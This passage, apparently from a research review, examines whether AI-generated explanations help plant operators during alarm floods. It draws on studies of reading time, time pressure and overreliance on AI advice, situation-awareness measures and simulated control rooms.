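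Even so, during a three-month pilot in one control room, all the operators at one console and half of those at the other chose the timeline over the traditional display. They said it helped them connect groups of alarms with particular equipment and tell old problems from new ones. A language model could do some of this in words, for example by stating that 14 of the last 20 alarms came from one compressor, but operators can see a cluster on a timeline without reading.

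### Fewer alarms and fewer manual steps

Another way to gain reading time is to show fewer alarms. In *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) tested this with 11 qualified operators in a high-fidelity simulation of an ethylene plant. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes four of the study's conditions in detail. Each scenario began when a refrigeration compressor shut down. The operator then had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and burning off excess gas in the flare.

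During this work, a valve stayed open after the operator tried to close it, but the display showed it as closed. The operators knew that a valve would fail but not which one. At Milford Haven, the control system had shown a closed valve as open.

In some scenarios, the operators received about 250 alarms. In others, software that adjusted the alarms to the state of the plant reduced them to about five. The researchers also varied whether an automatic program carried out most of the shutdown. The operator had to make about 120 control moves without the program and about eight with it.

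| Change | Operators' workload | Gas burned in the flare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 5 alarms instead of 250 | Lower | About the same |
| About 8 control moves instead of 120 | Lower | Lower |

Flaring was measured from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so a slower diagnosis would generally mean more gas flared. Cutting 98% of the alarms made the work feel easier, but the flaring data show no sign that it helped operators find the valve much sooner. A study with 11 operators could have missed a moderate improvement. Simonson and colleagues did find an overall effect of alarm management in a statistical test that considered workload and flaring together and included an intermediate level of alarm reduction.

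Automation improved both measures, but alarms are only part of what fills an operator's time. The scenarios lasted between 10 and 45 minutes, so even in the longest one, an operator making 120 moves would average one every 22 or 23 seconds. Reading a 200-word explanation would take about as long as the operator has for two moves. Automating routine moves would give operators more time to read explanations, which would otherwise be one more task on top of the 120 moves.

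Older studies also found that alarm filtering helped less than its designers had hoped. In one experiment with seven two-person crews, reviewed by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, software removed about half the alarms. The crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of those late in one, and filtering did little to prevent the drop.

In another experiment, Fujita gave nine three-person crews a system that sorted alarms by importance and marked them in different colours. The crews were no faster at identifying the first fault, but they found a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios. Fujita concluded that the system made crews less fixated on the first problem. Crews could easily lose this benefit if a long explanation of the first fault kept them occupied while the second developed.

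### One explanation for each fault

A single fault can set off dozens of alarms, so software could explain the fault once instead of explaining each alarm. The table shows how much reading this would save in a ten-minute flood like the average one at Sasol. The number of faults is an assumption, and each explanation is again 200 words long.

| One text for each | Number of texts | Reading time | Share of the ten minutes |
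| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 110 | 92 min | 917% |
| Different alarm | 30 | 25 min | 250% |
| Equipment area | 6 to 11 | 5 to 9 min | 50% to 92% |
| Fault | 2 | 1 min 40 s | 17% |

Operators don't have time to read a paragraph for every alarm, even after repeats are removed. Even short pointers of about 31 words each would take more than 14 minutes to read if all 110 alarms had one. One paragraph for each equipment area would barely fit in the 600 seconds at the upper end of the range, leaving almost no time to act. Reading one explanation for each of two faults would take 100 seconds, and reading two short pointers would take only about 16.

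This also fits evidence on how skilled operators work. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which a skilled operator faced with seven simultaneous alarms never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. They also cite a 1983 finding that only 7% of alarms led an operator to act. An explanation that picks out a few alarms would follow the same approach, provided it picks the ones that matter.

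Whether 100 seconds of reading is worthwhile depends on how long the operator would take to find the faults alone. Even one 50-second explanation is a waste if an experienced operator would recognise the fault in ten seconds. But an explanation could be an excellent use of the time if its diagnosis is right and the fault is as hard to find as the one at Milford Haven, which two people failed to work out in 11 minutes. The display experiments cannot show how often an explanation would be worth reading, because none of them gave operators a written diagnosis.

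Grouping alarms by fault also requires software that can tell which alarms have a common cause, which is much of the diagnostic problem. The idea is older than language models. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report describes systems that hide alarms that follow from a known cause, such as a low-flow alarm after a pump has stopped, or that recognise the pattern of alarms typical of an event and name the event. It also points out a paradox in generating such messages, since they can draw attention to something an overloaded operator would miss but also put more on the screen. A per-fault explanation reduces reading only if the individual alarms become less prominent when it appears.

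Hiding those alarms is also risky. Ten of the 12 nuclear operators in the experiment preferred the strongest filtering, but they wanted to be able to call up the hidden alarms, partly to confirm that events were unfolding as expected. Several worried that the software might remove something important. If one text replaces 50 alarms and its diagnosis is wrong, the operator may need those alarms to notice the mistake.

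The calculation also assumes that the explanations don't change. Early in a flood, the software has received only some of the alarms and may have to revise its diagnosis. If it rewrites both explanations twice, an operator who reads every version will read six paragraphs and spend 300 seconds, half of the ten minutes. Marking only what has changed would reduce the reading time, but the operator would still have to remember the earlier version and decide whether the change affects an action already under way.

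One explanation per fault also won't help much with a fault that the software hasn't recognised. In the ethylene simulation, a language model given the same readings as the operators could have explained the compressor shutdown correctly, but the operators already had a written procedure for that. They needed to find the open valve, which the model's input would have shown as closed.

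## Does time pressure increase reliance on AI advice?

Operators who have no time to read an explanation can still follow the recommendation that comes with it. Experimenters have tested whether people do this by giving them AI advice and varying how long they have to decide. To find out what the explanation contributes, an experiment also has to show the same recommendation with and without reasons, and then calculate

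(rise in overreliance under time pressure with reasons) − (rise in overreliance under time pressure without them).

Experiments can test whether explanations make hurried people more or less likely to follow wrong advice by measuring how much time pressure increases this error with and without explanations. Marusich and colleagues compared predictions with and without generated text but set no time limit. Most experiments that do set a time limit measured the increase only with explanations or only without them. None of them involved alarms, and only one recruited professionals to do a task from their own work.

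### Recommendations without reasons

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people recruited online whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system answer "same" or "different" without giving reasons, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. They knew the system was right in 92.3% of cases. The first answers in the table are calculated from the published averages.

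| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Changed their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |

Hua and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more often after a shorter look, and conclude that time pressure increased reliance. But participants also got more first answers wrong after a shorter look, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. At all three viewing times, they changed between 46 and 49 answers for every 100 wrong first answers. They seem to have deferred more often mainly because they had more mistakes to correct, and only slightly because they were more willing to defer.

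When the system was wrong, the share of correct answers fell by 44% between the first and final answers after a two-second look, and by 31% after a ten-second look. This difference was not significant (p = .29), but the test was weak because there were only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that turned out to be too easy, found no significant effects.

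Other studies, in which the aids gave no explanations, suggest that time pressure increases reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task were more likely to depend on an automated aid when they were hurried. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image and used mouse movements to record how much of the image they searched. Participants searched less under time pressure and when they had a highly reliable aid. Hurried people can therefore check less even when the aid gives no written explanation.

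### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave online participants a logic puzzle in which they acted as doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules, such as "brain fog leads to low blood pressure". Participants had to choose the medicine whose rules used the most symptoms. The study included time pressure, but no operators and no text from a language model.

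In one published puzzle, the AI recommends tranquilizers because the alien has low blood pressure. Low blood pressure isn't on the symptom list, but brain fog is, and a participant can use the rules to confirm the low blood pressure from that. The rules also allow vitamins, which use fewer of the symptoms. If the AI had recommended vitamins, the participant could have confirmed every step of its reasoning and still missed the better medicine.

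The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70. Participants under time pressure saw a timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the second timer turned red and showed negative numbers, but participants could still answer.

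In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, which was not a significant difference (p = .13). But people kept working fast after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers were a poor comparison. If operators behave the same way, habits from alarm floods could carry over into quiet shifts.

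Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. Some had no AI advice, some saw the advice with the puzzle, some had to answer before seeing it, and the rest got a random mixture.

| | Average score, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
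| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = .008) when the advice was on screen from the start. This is the clearest evidence that hurried people follow more bad advice. The scores of the three groups with AI did not differ significantly, with or without timers.

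Overreliance could rise by 18 percentage points without a large fall in the average score because Swaroop and colleagues counted inferior medicines, which earned half credit, as well as wrong ones. If the rise applied equally to both, and participants would otherwise have found the best medicine, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.18 × 1 for wrong medicines plus 0.2 × 0.18 × 0.5 for inferior ones, or about 0.05 points per puzzle. The observed fall was 0.03. The loss might be larger in a plant, because an operator gets no partial credit for a plausible diagnosis that leaves the fault in place.

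People who saw the advice from the start also got through more puzzles. With timers, they scored about 1.1 points a minute (average score divided by average time), compared with 0.8 for people who answered before seeing the advice and 0.7 for people without AI. In an alarm flood, the extra speed could outweigh the extra errors, provided that the errors do little harm.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because every recommendation came with one. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would produce similar results. Each explanation was a single intermediate symptom that participants could verify using the rules on the screen, so it had little in common with a 200-word paragraph.

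### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to professional work. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The display explained the AI's estimate with example images and marks on the cells it had detected, not with generated text. Because these explanations always accompanied the estimate, this study can't separate their effect from that of the estimate either.

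Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight the pathologists gave to the AI:

weight = |assisted estimate − estimate alone| ÷ (|assisted estimate − AI's estimate| + |assisted estimate − estimate alone|).

A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept the original estimate, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017). For a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40%, this increase would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%.

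Part of this small rise may reflect random variation in the estimates rather than reliance on the AI. The formula uses absolute distances, so any change in an estimate counts as weight on the AI, even a change away from its advice. A pathologist who estimated 20% in the first round, ignored the AI's 40%, and said 15% in the second would receive a weight of 0.17. If estimates made in ten seconds vary more between rounds, the average weight would rise without any extra influence from the AI.

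Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicted the pathologist's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. The coefficient for the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The model accounts for the direction in which pathologists changed their estimates. However, if hurried first estimates are noisier, they will predict the final estimates less well, which could raise the AI's coefficient even if pathologists relied on it no more than before. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a rise in the AI's weight from 0.49 to 0.55, but it apparently uses the same 560 judgements, so it does not independently confirm the result.

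The AI's errors did not mislead pathologists more often under time pressure. Both with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assisted assessments, a pathologist who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread within both, that difference could easily be due to chance.

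### Time pressure with and without reasons

Only one of these experiments compared generated text with no text and also varied time pressure. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) recruited 302 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation from ChatGPT of fewer than 50 words.

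Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The ordinary rule paid a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer. Under payment pressure, participants also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under time pressure, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. People working alone are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

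Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first resisted wrong advice. Under the ordinary rule, people who saw generated explanations did better on both measures than people who saw none. This is surprising because ChatGPT had written a defence of whichever answer the AI gave. Perhaps its defences of wrong answers were less convincing, but Haduong and Smith did not test that.

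Time pressure lowered both measures in the group with generated text (p = .028 and .009 after correction for multiple tests). Participants switched to correct advice less often, whereas a general increase in reliance on the AI would have made them switch more often, so the result looks more like a loss of the ability to tell good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead attribute the decline to heavier reliance, and one participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

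Hurried reading could explain that loss. At 238 words a minute, a review would take 11 to 30 seconds to read, and an explanation could add another 12 seconds. Participants under time pressure took an average of 20 seconds per review. If the group with generated text also averaged 20 seconds, many of its members must have skimmed the review, the explanation or both.

The experiment does not show that generated text made people more vulnerable to time pressure. Time pressure also lowered both measures for people who saw highlighted words, and it made people with no explanation worse at resisting wrong advice. Haduong and Smith did not test whether the decline was larger with text, because their statistical models had no term for the interaction between time pressure and explanation type.

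Their accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They report that generated text raised accuracy, but their results table lists identical accuracies for all three groups.

The risk of losing money affected people differently from time pressure. People who faced it spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Those given generated explanations became worse at resisting wrong advice. The extra care has little value if the explanation gives people nothing they can check.

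In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to choose between two vehicles and varied how much of the aid's reasoning appeared on the screen. In an earlier experiment with a 25-second limit, students took about 11 or 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so the 12-second limit probably cut many decisions short.

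Participants used the aid less accurately and reported more workload when they had only 12 seconds. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. A hurried person may therefore still do better with reasons than without them, but probably not as well as someone with more time. The drop in accuracy is not direct evidence that reliance increased, because it could come from rejecting more good advice as well as from following more bad advice.

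The reasons in this experiment were graphs and symbols, and prose probably takes longer to use. Spillner and colleagues found that text slowed people's decisions more than a bar chart did, even without a time limit.

### Why time pressure might raise reliance

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first figure or answer one sees and adjust too little from it. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that an AI recommendation acts as an anchor and that people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner.

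In the coolant example, the classifier gives a 72% probability of a blocked strainer. Suppose that a full check of the readings would lower the operator's estimate from 72% to 40%, and that every ten seconds of checking closes half of the remaining gap. The estimate would fall to 56% after ten seconds, 48% after 20 and 44% after 30. An operator who acts on any diagnosis above 50% would switch strainers if interrupted after ten seconds but not after 20, even with the same trust in the software.

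Time pressure can also narrow people's search. They take in and remember less of the available information, and tend to drop whatever seems least important. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high. Most of the additional errors were missed targets, with a smaller rise in false alarms, as one would expect if people stopped looking too soon. An operator who stops early will miss evidence against a diagnosis if it is on another display, even if the explanation did not affect what the operator believed.

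The remaining possibility is that people deliberately check less to save time. Fewer checks are worthwhile when each second is more valuable. Someone who reasons this way would rely more on an AI under pressure, but only if the AI is likely to do better than a hurried person would.

These mechanisms can operate together, but they make different predictions.

| Mechanism | Prediction that would help to identify it |
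| --- | --- |
| Anchoring | Less time raises reliance when the advice comes first, but lowers it when people have already formed their own answer |
| Narrowed search | Hurried people open or look at fewer readings, and mostly miss errors that are visible only in the readings they skipped |
| Saving time | Reliance rises with a good aid, but not with one that people know to be poor, and rises less when errors are expensive |

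The evidence on order gives anchoring some support. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, as if their own answer had become the anchor. In the alien task, however, overreliance among people who answered first rose slightly under time pressure, from 36% to 44%. The timers in the alien task hurried people's first answers as well as their second ones, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

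The pathologists moved their estimates towards the AI's even when the AI's were less accurate than their own, though they moved them less in those cases. Anchoring would explain why bad advice influenced them at all, but the smaller shift shows that they could partly recognise it.

Rieger and Manzey recorded where people searched, and their recordings directly support narrowed search. But people would also search less if they were saving time on purpose, so the recordings don't show which mechanism is responsible. In a better test, experimenters would tell operators that the aid is right 60% or 95% of the time, vary the deadline, and record which readings the operators open. If operators are saving time on purpose, they should keep checking the 60% aid when the deadline gets shorter, but if their search narrows involuntarily, they should check both aids less.

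What an explanation should do depends on why the operator relies on the advice. If the operator is anchored on the AI's diagnosis, showing the evidence first might help. If the operator is checking fewer sources of information, the explanation should put the decisive reading on the same display. If the operator is sensibly saving time, the best remedy may be a more accurate aid.

### When following the advice is sensible

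Relying more on AI under time pressure may be the right response, because time pressure worsens people's performance but not the software's. In the alien task, people without AI scored 0.66 when unhurried, close to the AI's 0.70. With timers, they scored 0.51, and the AI's lead grew from 0.04 to 0.19. Following the AI more often was therefore reasonable, even though it meant following more of its mistakes.

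The pathologists' results are similar. When they worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. With the AI, it rose only from 11.7 to 12.2, although the AI's benefit was not significantly larger under time pressure (p = .46). Rieger and Manzey found that time pressure made unaided people worse at finding targets but did not measurably harm the performance of people with a highly reliable aid.

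This works only if the aid is good enough. In the luggage-screening experiment, people were slightly less accurate with the automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

Even with a highly reliable aid, people in the study by Rieger and Manzey always did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hua and colleagues found the same in a task with faces, where participants were between 78% and 80% correct whatever the time limit, while the system alone scored 92.3%. Participants in both studies would have done better by accepting every verdict, so they lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

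Time pressure can correct people's tendency to underuse a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and matched or beat its performance. In the paper's own experiment, time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

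But operators are usually given the final decision so that they can catch the software's errors, and they can't do that if they accept everything. As a rough estimate, the published face-matching counts imply that in 100 comparisons, participants' final decisions would have overruled about two of the system's eight wrong verdicts and about 15 of its 92 correct ones. At that rate, human review is worthwhile only if following a wrong verdict does at least seven or eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

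In a plant, it may well do that much harm, so relying more on the aid could make the operator and aid more accurate overall while letting through the few errors that matter most.

Some people use the advice without giving up their own judgement. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. When advice was shown from the start, the group that overrelied less scored significantly higher than the AI alone, even under time pressure (p = .002), while the other group did not. This comparison is partly circular, because following wrong advice lowers a person's score by definition. But people who overrelied in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second, so the difference between the groups was fairly stable.

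### Ten minutes or thirty with a chatbot

Generated text can be most useful when time is short, at least for longer tasks. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people recruited online to act as city councillors in a water-contamination dispute. Participants received seven documents about the dispute and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluting company's offer. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

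The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about which sources to trust, and lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

| Chatbot access | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

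With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only near the end. They also scored higher than people with no access, but that difference was not significant. With 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot near the end scored higher than those who had it from the start, but none of the differences between individual groups was significant. Overall, the effect of access depended on the time available (p < .001).

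People who had the chatbot throughout a 30-minute session remembered less of the documents than people who worked without it. They were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, with 34% of their ratings correct compared with 44%. In ten-minute sessions, memory was similarly poor in every group, with or without the chatbot.

The study's lowest score came from people who had ten minutes to write an essay and got the chatbot only for the last third of that time. Of that group, 38% said they had been unable to use it effectively. An explanation that appears after an operator has begun to diagnose a fault could arrive too late in the same way. The operator would not need to type anything, but would still have to stop, read it and decide whether to start again. However, the study does not measure whether people accept recommendations, and it cannot separate advice from explanation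 because participants could ask the chatbot for anything. Writing an essay in ten minutes is also a different kind of pressure from responding to an alarm in 20 seconds.

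## Do explanations improve situation awareness?

An operator can take the right action without knowing what is happening in the plant. For example, an operator who follows a correct recommendation to switch strainers restores the coolant flow, but may not be able to tell whether the switch worked or notice that something else is failing. People who favour explanations expect them to improve the operator's situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Few studies have tested this with generated text, so most of the evidence comes from other displays and AI aids.

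### Freezes, prompts and self-ratings

Researchers mainly use three methods to measure situation awareness. One is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks every screen. The operator then answers questions from memory about the current readings, what they mean and what will happen next. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records, resumes the scenario and repeats the process a few minutes later.

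With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A prompt signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how long it took, since an operator with good awareness should either know the answer or know where to look.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in after the scenario. They rate their understanding of the situation (*U*), the demands it made on their attention (*D*) and the attention they had to give (*S*). The score is

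SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

Suppose an operator's ratings add up to 12 for understanding, 15 for demand and 18 for attention, for a score of 12 − 15 + 18 = 15. The score could rise to 18 without the operator learning anything new about the plant. This would happen if an explanation made the operator feel better informed and understanding rose to 15, or if the scenario felt less demanding and demand fell to 12.

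| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAT | What the operator remembers when the screens go blank | Facts the operator had not memorised but could have found in a second |
| SPAM | How quickly and correctly the operator answers with the displays on | Awareness at the busiest moments, when operators put off the question |
| SART | How well informed the operator feels | Mistakes the operator is unaware of |

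*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM using 243 studies. Sensitivity, roughly how often a measure detects a difference between conditions, was 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. SPAM also interfered with the operator's task in 40% of the studies examined, and its results were confounded with workload. Endsley did not find that SAGAT interfered with performance or depended too heavily on memory. She invented SAGAT, so an independent comparison would be welcome, but the problems she reports with SPAM are what one would expect from questioning people while they work.

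Self-ratings can differ from both. Endsley's company, SA Technologies, lists an earlier meta-analysis of hers entitled *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*.

### A freeze during an alarm flood

Generated text creates a problem for all three methods, because an operator may be able to answer the questions from the text alone. Suppose the coolant explanation appears at 14:32, in the middle of an alarm flood. It gives a coolant flow of 41 m³/h, a blocked strainer as the cause and about 13 minutes until an automatic shutdown. Another 22 alarms arrive over the next two minutes, the average rate in the simulated floods at Sasol. The operator reads the explanation, acknowledges alarms and never opens the coolant display. At 14:34 the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks one question at each level of awareness.

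The last two columns of the table give the correct answers for two versions of the scenario. In one, the explanation is right and conditions have continued as predicted. In the other, the coolant valve is slowly closing although its sensor shows it open, and the reactor is now heating by 1 °C a minute instead of 0.6.

| Question | Operator's answer, from the text | Blocked strainer | Closing valve |
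| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving: what is the coolant flow? | 41 m³/h | 41 m³/h | 35 m³/h |
| Understanding: why is the reactor heating up? | Blocked strainer | Blocked strainer | Closing valve |
| Foreseeing: how long until automatic shutdown? | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |

An operator who hasn't looked at the plant still gets all three answers right if the strainer is blocked. If the valve is closing instead, the same operator gets all three wrong and believes there is nearly twice as much time left as there is.

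By comparison, an operator with no explanation who watches the coolant display but can't work out the cause answers two of the three questions correctly in both versions. If every explanation in an experiment were accurate, measured awareness would therefore rise from 67% without the text to 100% with it. If the explanation were right 72% of the time, readers would average 72%, only slightly better than the operator without it, and the average would not show the cases in which they got all three questions wrong.

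SPAM would not solve the problem, because the paragraph might still be on the screen and the operator could read the answers from it. With SART, the operator might feel equally well informed in both versions, since text alone can make people more confident.

A better test would include some wrong or outdated explanations. It would also include questions about things the explanations don't cover, such as the pressure drop across the strainer or which other equipment has new alarms. If operators with explanations still did better on those questions, the explanations would have helped them understand the plant. If they did better only on questions about what the explanations cover, the experiment would mainly have tested whether they read them.

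### Knowing the plant and knowing the AI

An explanation may also improve an operator's awareness of the AI without improving their awareness of the plant. For example, an operator may know that the classifier chose a blocked strainer because coolant flow fell, but not know whether the strainer is actually blocked. Awareness of the AI can help an operator judge its advice, but it can't replace checking the instruments. Many experiments on transparency measure a mixture of the two kinds of awareness.

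*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They did this in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity, with four levels of transparency that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The navigators were professionals doing a task from their own field, but the experiment did not test generated text or the effect of a deadline.

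Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that greater transparency cancelled the effect of complexity on how well navigators understood the system's reasoning.

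That exception is encouraging because operators most need help in complicated situations, though it concerns awareness of the AI. Showing more of the system's reasoning should help people answer questions about it, but that does not mean they would notice a ship the system had missed.

The longer comprehension time also matters more in an alarm flood than it might on a ship's bridge. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying their findings to time-critical work.

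### Written updates from remote robots

An early study of written explanations shows more clearly the difference between knowing the AI and knowing its surroundings. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write updates about the behaviour of simulated marine robots. Operators of marine robots often can't see them and depend on the information they send back.

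In a separate test, 21 people from the robotics industry and universities watched recordings of simulated missions with three styles of explanation. Causal explanations gave the reason for the robot's current behaviour, contrastive ones gave the reason it wasn't doing something else, and counterfactual ones described what it would do if conditions changed. At set times, participants answered questions with three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%.

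| Explanation style | Robot's internal state | Robot's surroundings | Robot's decisions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 68% | 47% | 100% | 76% |
| Contrastive | 36% | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| Counterfactual | 56% | 77% | 55% | 60% |

Causal explanations had the best overall score. People who read them correctly answered every question about the robot's decisions, but fewer than half of the questions about where it was and what was near it. Alarm explanations are usually causal, so they could have the same weakness. An operator might know why the AI recommends an action but lose track of the rest of the plant.

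The samples were very small, though. The percentages are consistent with about 63 answers for each style. For the causal style, these would include 15 answers about surroundings, seven of them right. The styles were also presented differently. Causal explanations appeared as captions, while participants had to select questions to get the other two kinds, which may have directed their attention differently.

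Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved awareness because participants did better than random guessing with every style of explanation. But participants also watched a video of the mission, and no group watched it without explanations, so they might have done just as well with the video alone. The paper also doesn't specify whether a language model or a template produced the explanations in this test.

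In a preference test, participants chose expert-written templates 70% of the time and the language model's text 15% of the time, and mostly liked both in the remaining cases. The preference for templates is weaker than it looks because each choice offered two templates and one generated text, so picking one option at random would have selected a template 67% of the time.

Gavriilidis and colleagues also cite a more favourable 2022 study of automated driving by Avetisyan and colleagues, in which text explanations improved all three levels of situation awareness.

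Later experiments with generated explanations, such as those by Kim and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, measured reliance and accuracy instead of awareness. Zhi and colleagues came closer to measuring awareness when they found that constant access to a chatbot reduced how much people remembered of their documents after 30 minutes. A ready-made diagnosis could similarly reduce what operators learn from their displays, although writing an essay is very different from responding to an alarm.

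### AI guidance in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria tested awareness, workload and performance together on a task that closely resembles alarm response (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. They were split into four groups of 23.

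| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | Screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | Screen | Yes |

The AI combined a probabilistic model of the process with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error. It did not use a language model. When it detected a fault, it showed the operator a short list of actions in a box on the screen. In one scenario, the probabilistic model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h, and the reinforcement-learning model narrowed this to 5.6. The system could also name the fault and its possible consequences, but it gave much less reasoning than a typical generated explanation.

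Each participant faced three scenarios of up to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump's power. The third combined a cooling fault with an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator could repair the fault.

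Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared each group with the one before it, using data from 87 participants.

| Change | Scenarios 1 and 2 | Scenario 3 (alarm flood) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking the alarms | Fewer alarms in scenario 1 (p = .033) | Fewer failures (p = .034), and the reactor stayed under control for longer (p = .002) |
| Moving procedures from paper to screen | Faster response in scenario 1 (p = .029) | No significant difference in outcomes |
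| Adding AI guidance | Faster reaction and recovery in both (p < .001), and safer outcomes in scenario 2 (p = .004) | No significant difference in outcomes |

People with AI guidance dealt with the simpler faults much faster than people who had only the screen procedures. In the second scenario, they also set the pump's power closer to the value in the procedure (p = .001), and the consequences for the tank were less serious. But their failure rate was not significantly lower in either scenario. In the alarm flood, the AI gave no measurable benefit. People with the AI kept the reactor under control for less time than those without it, but the difference was not significant (p = .06).

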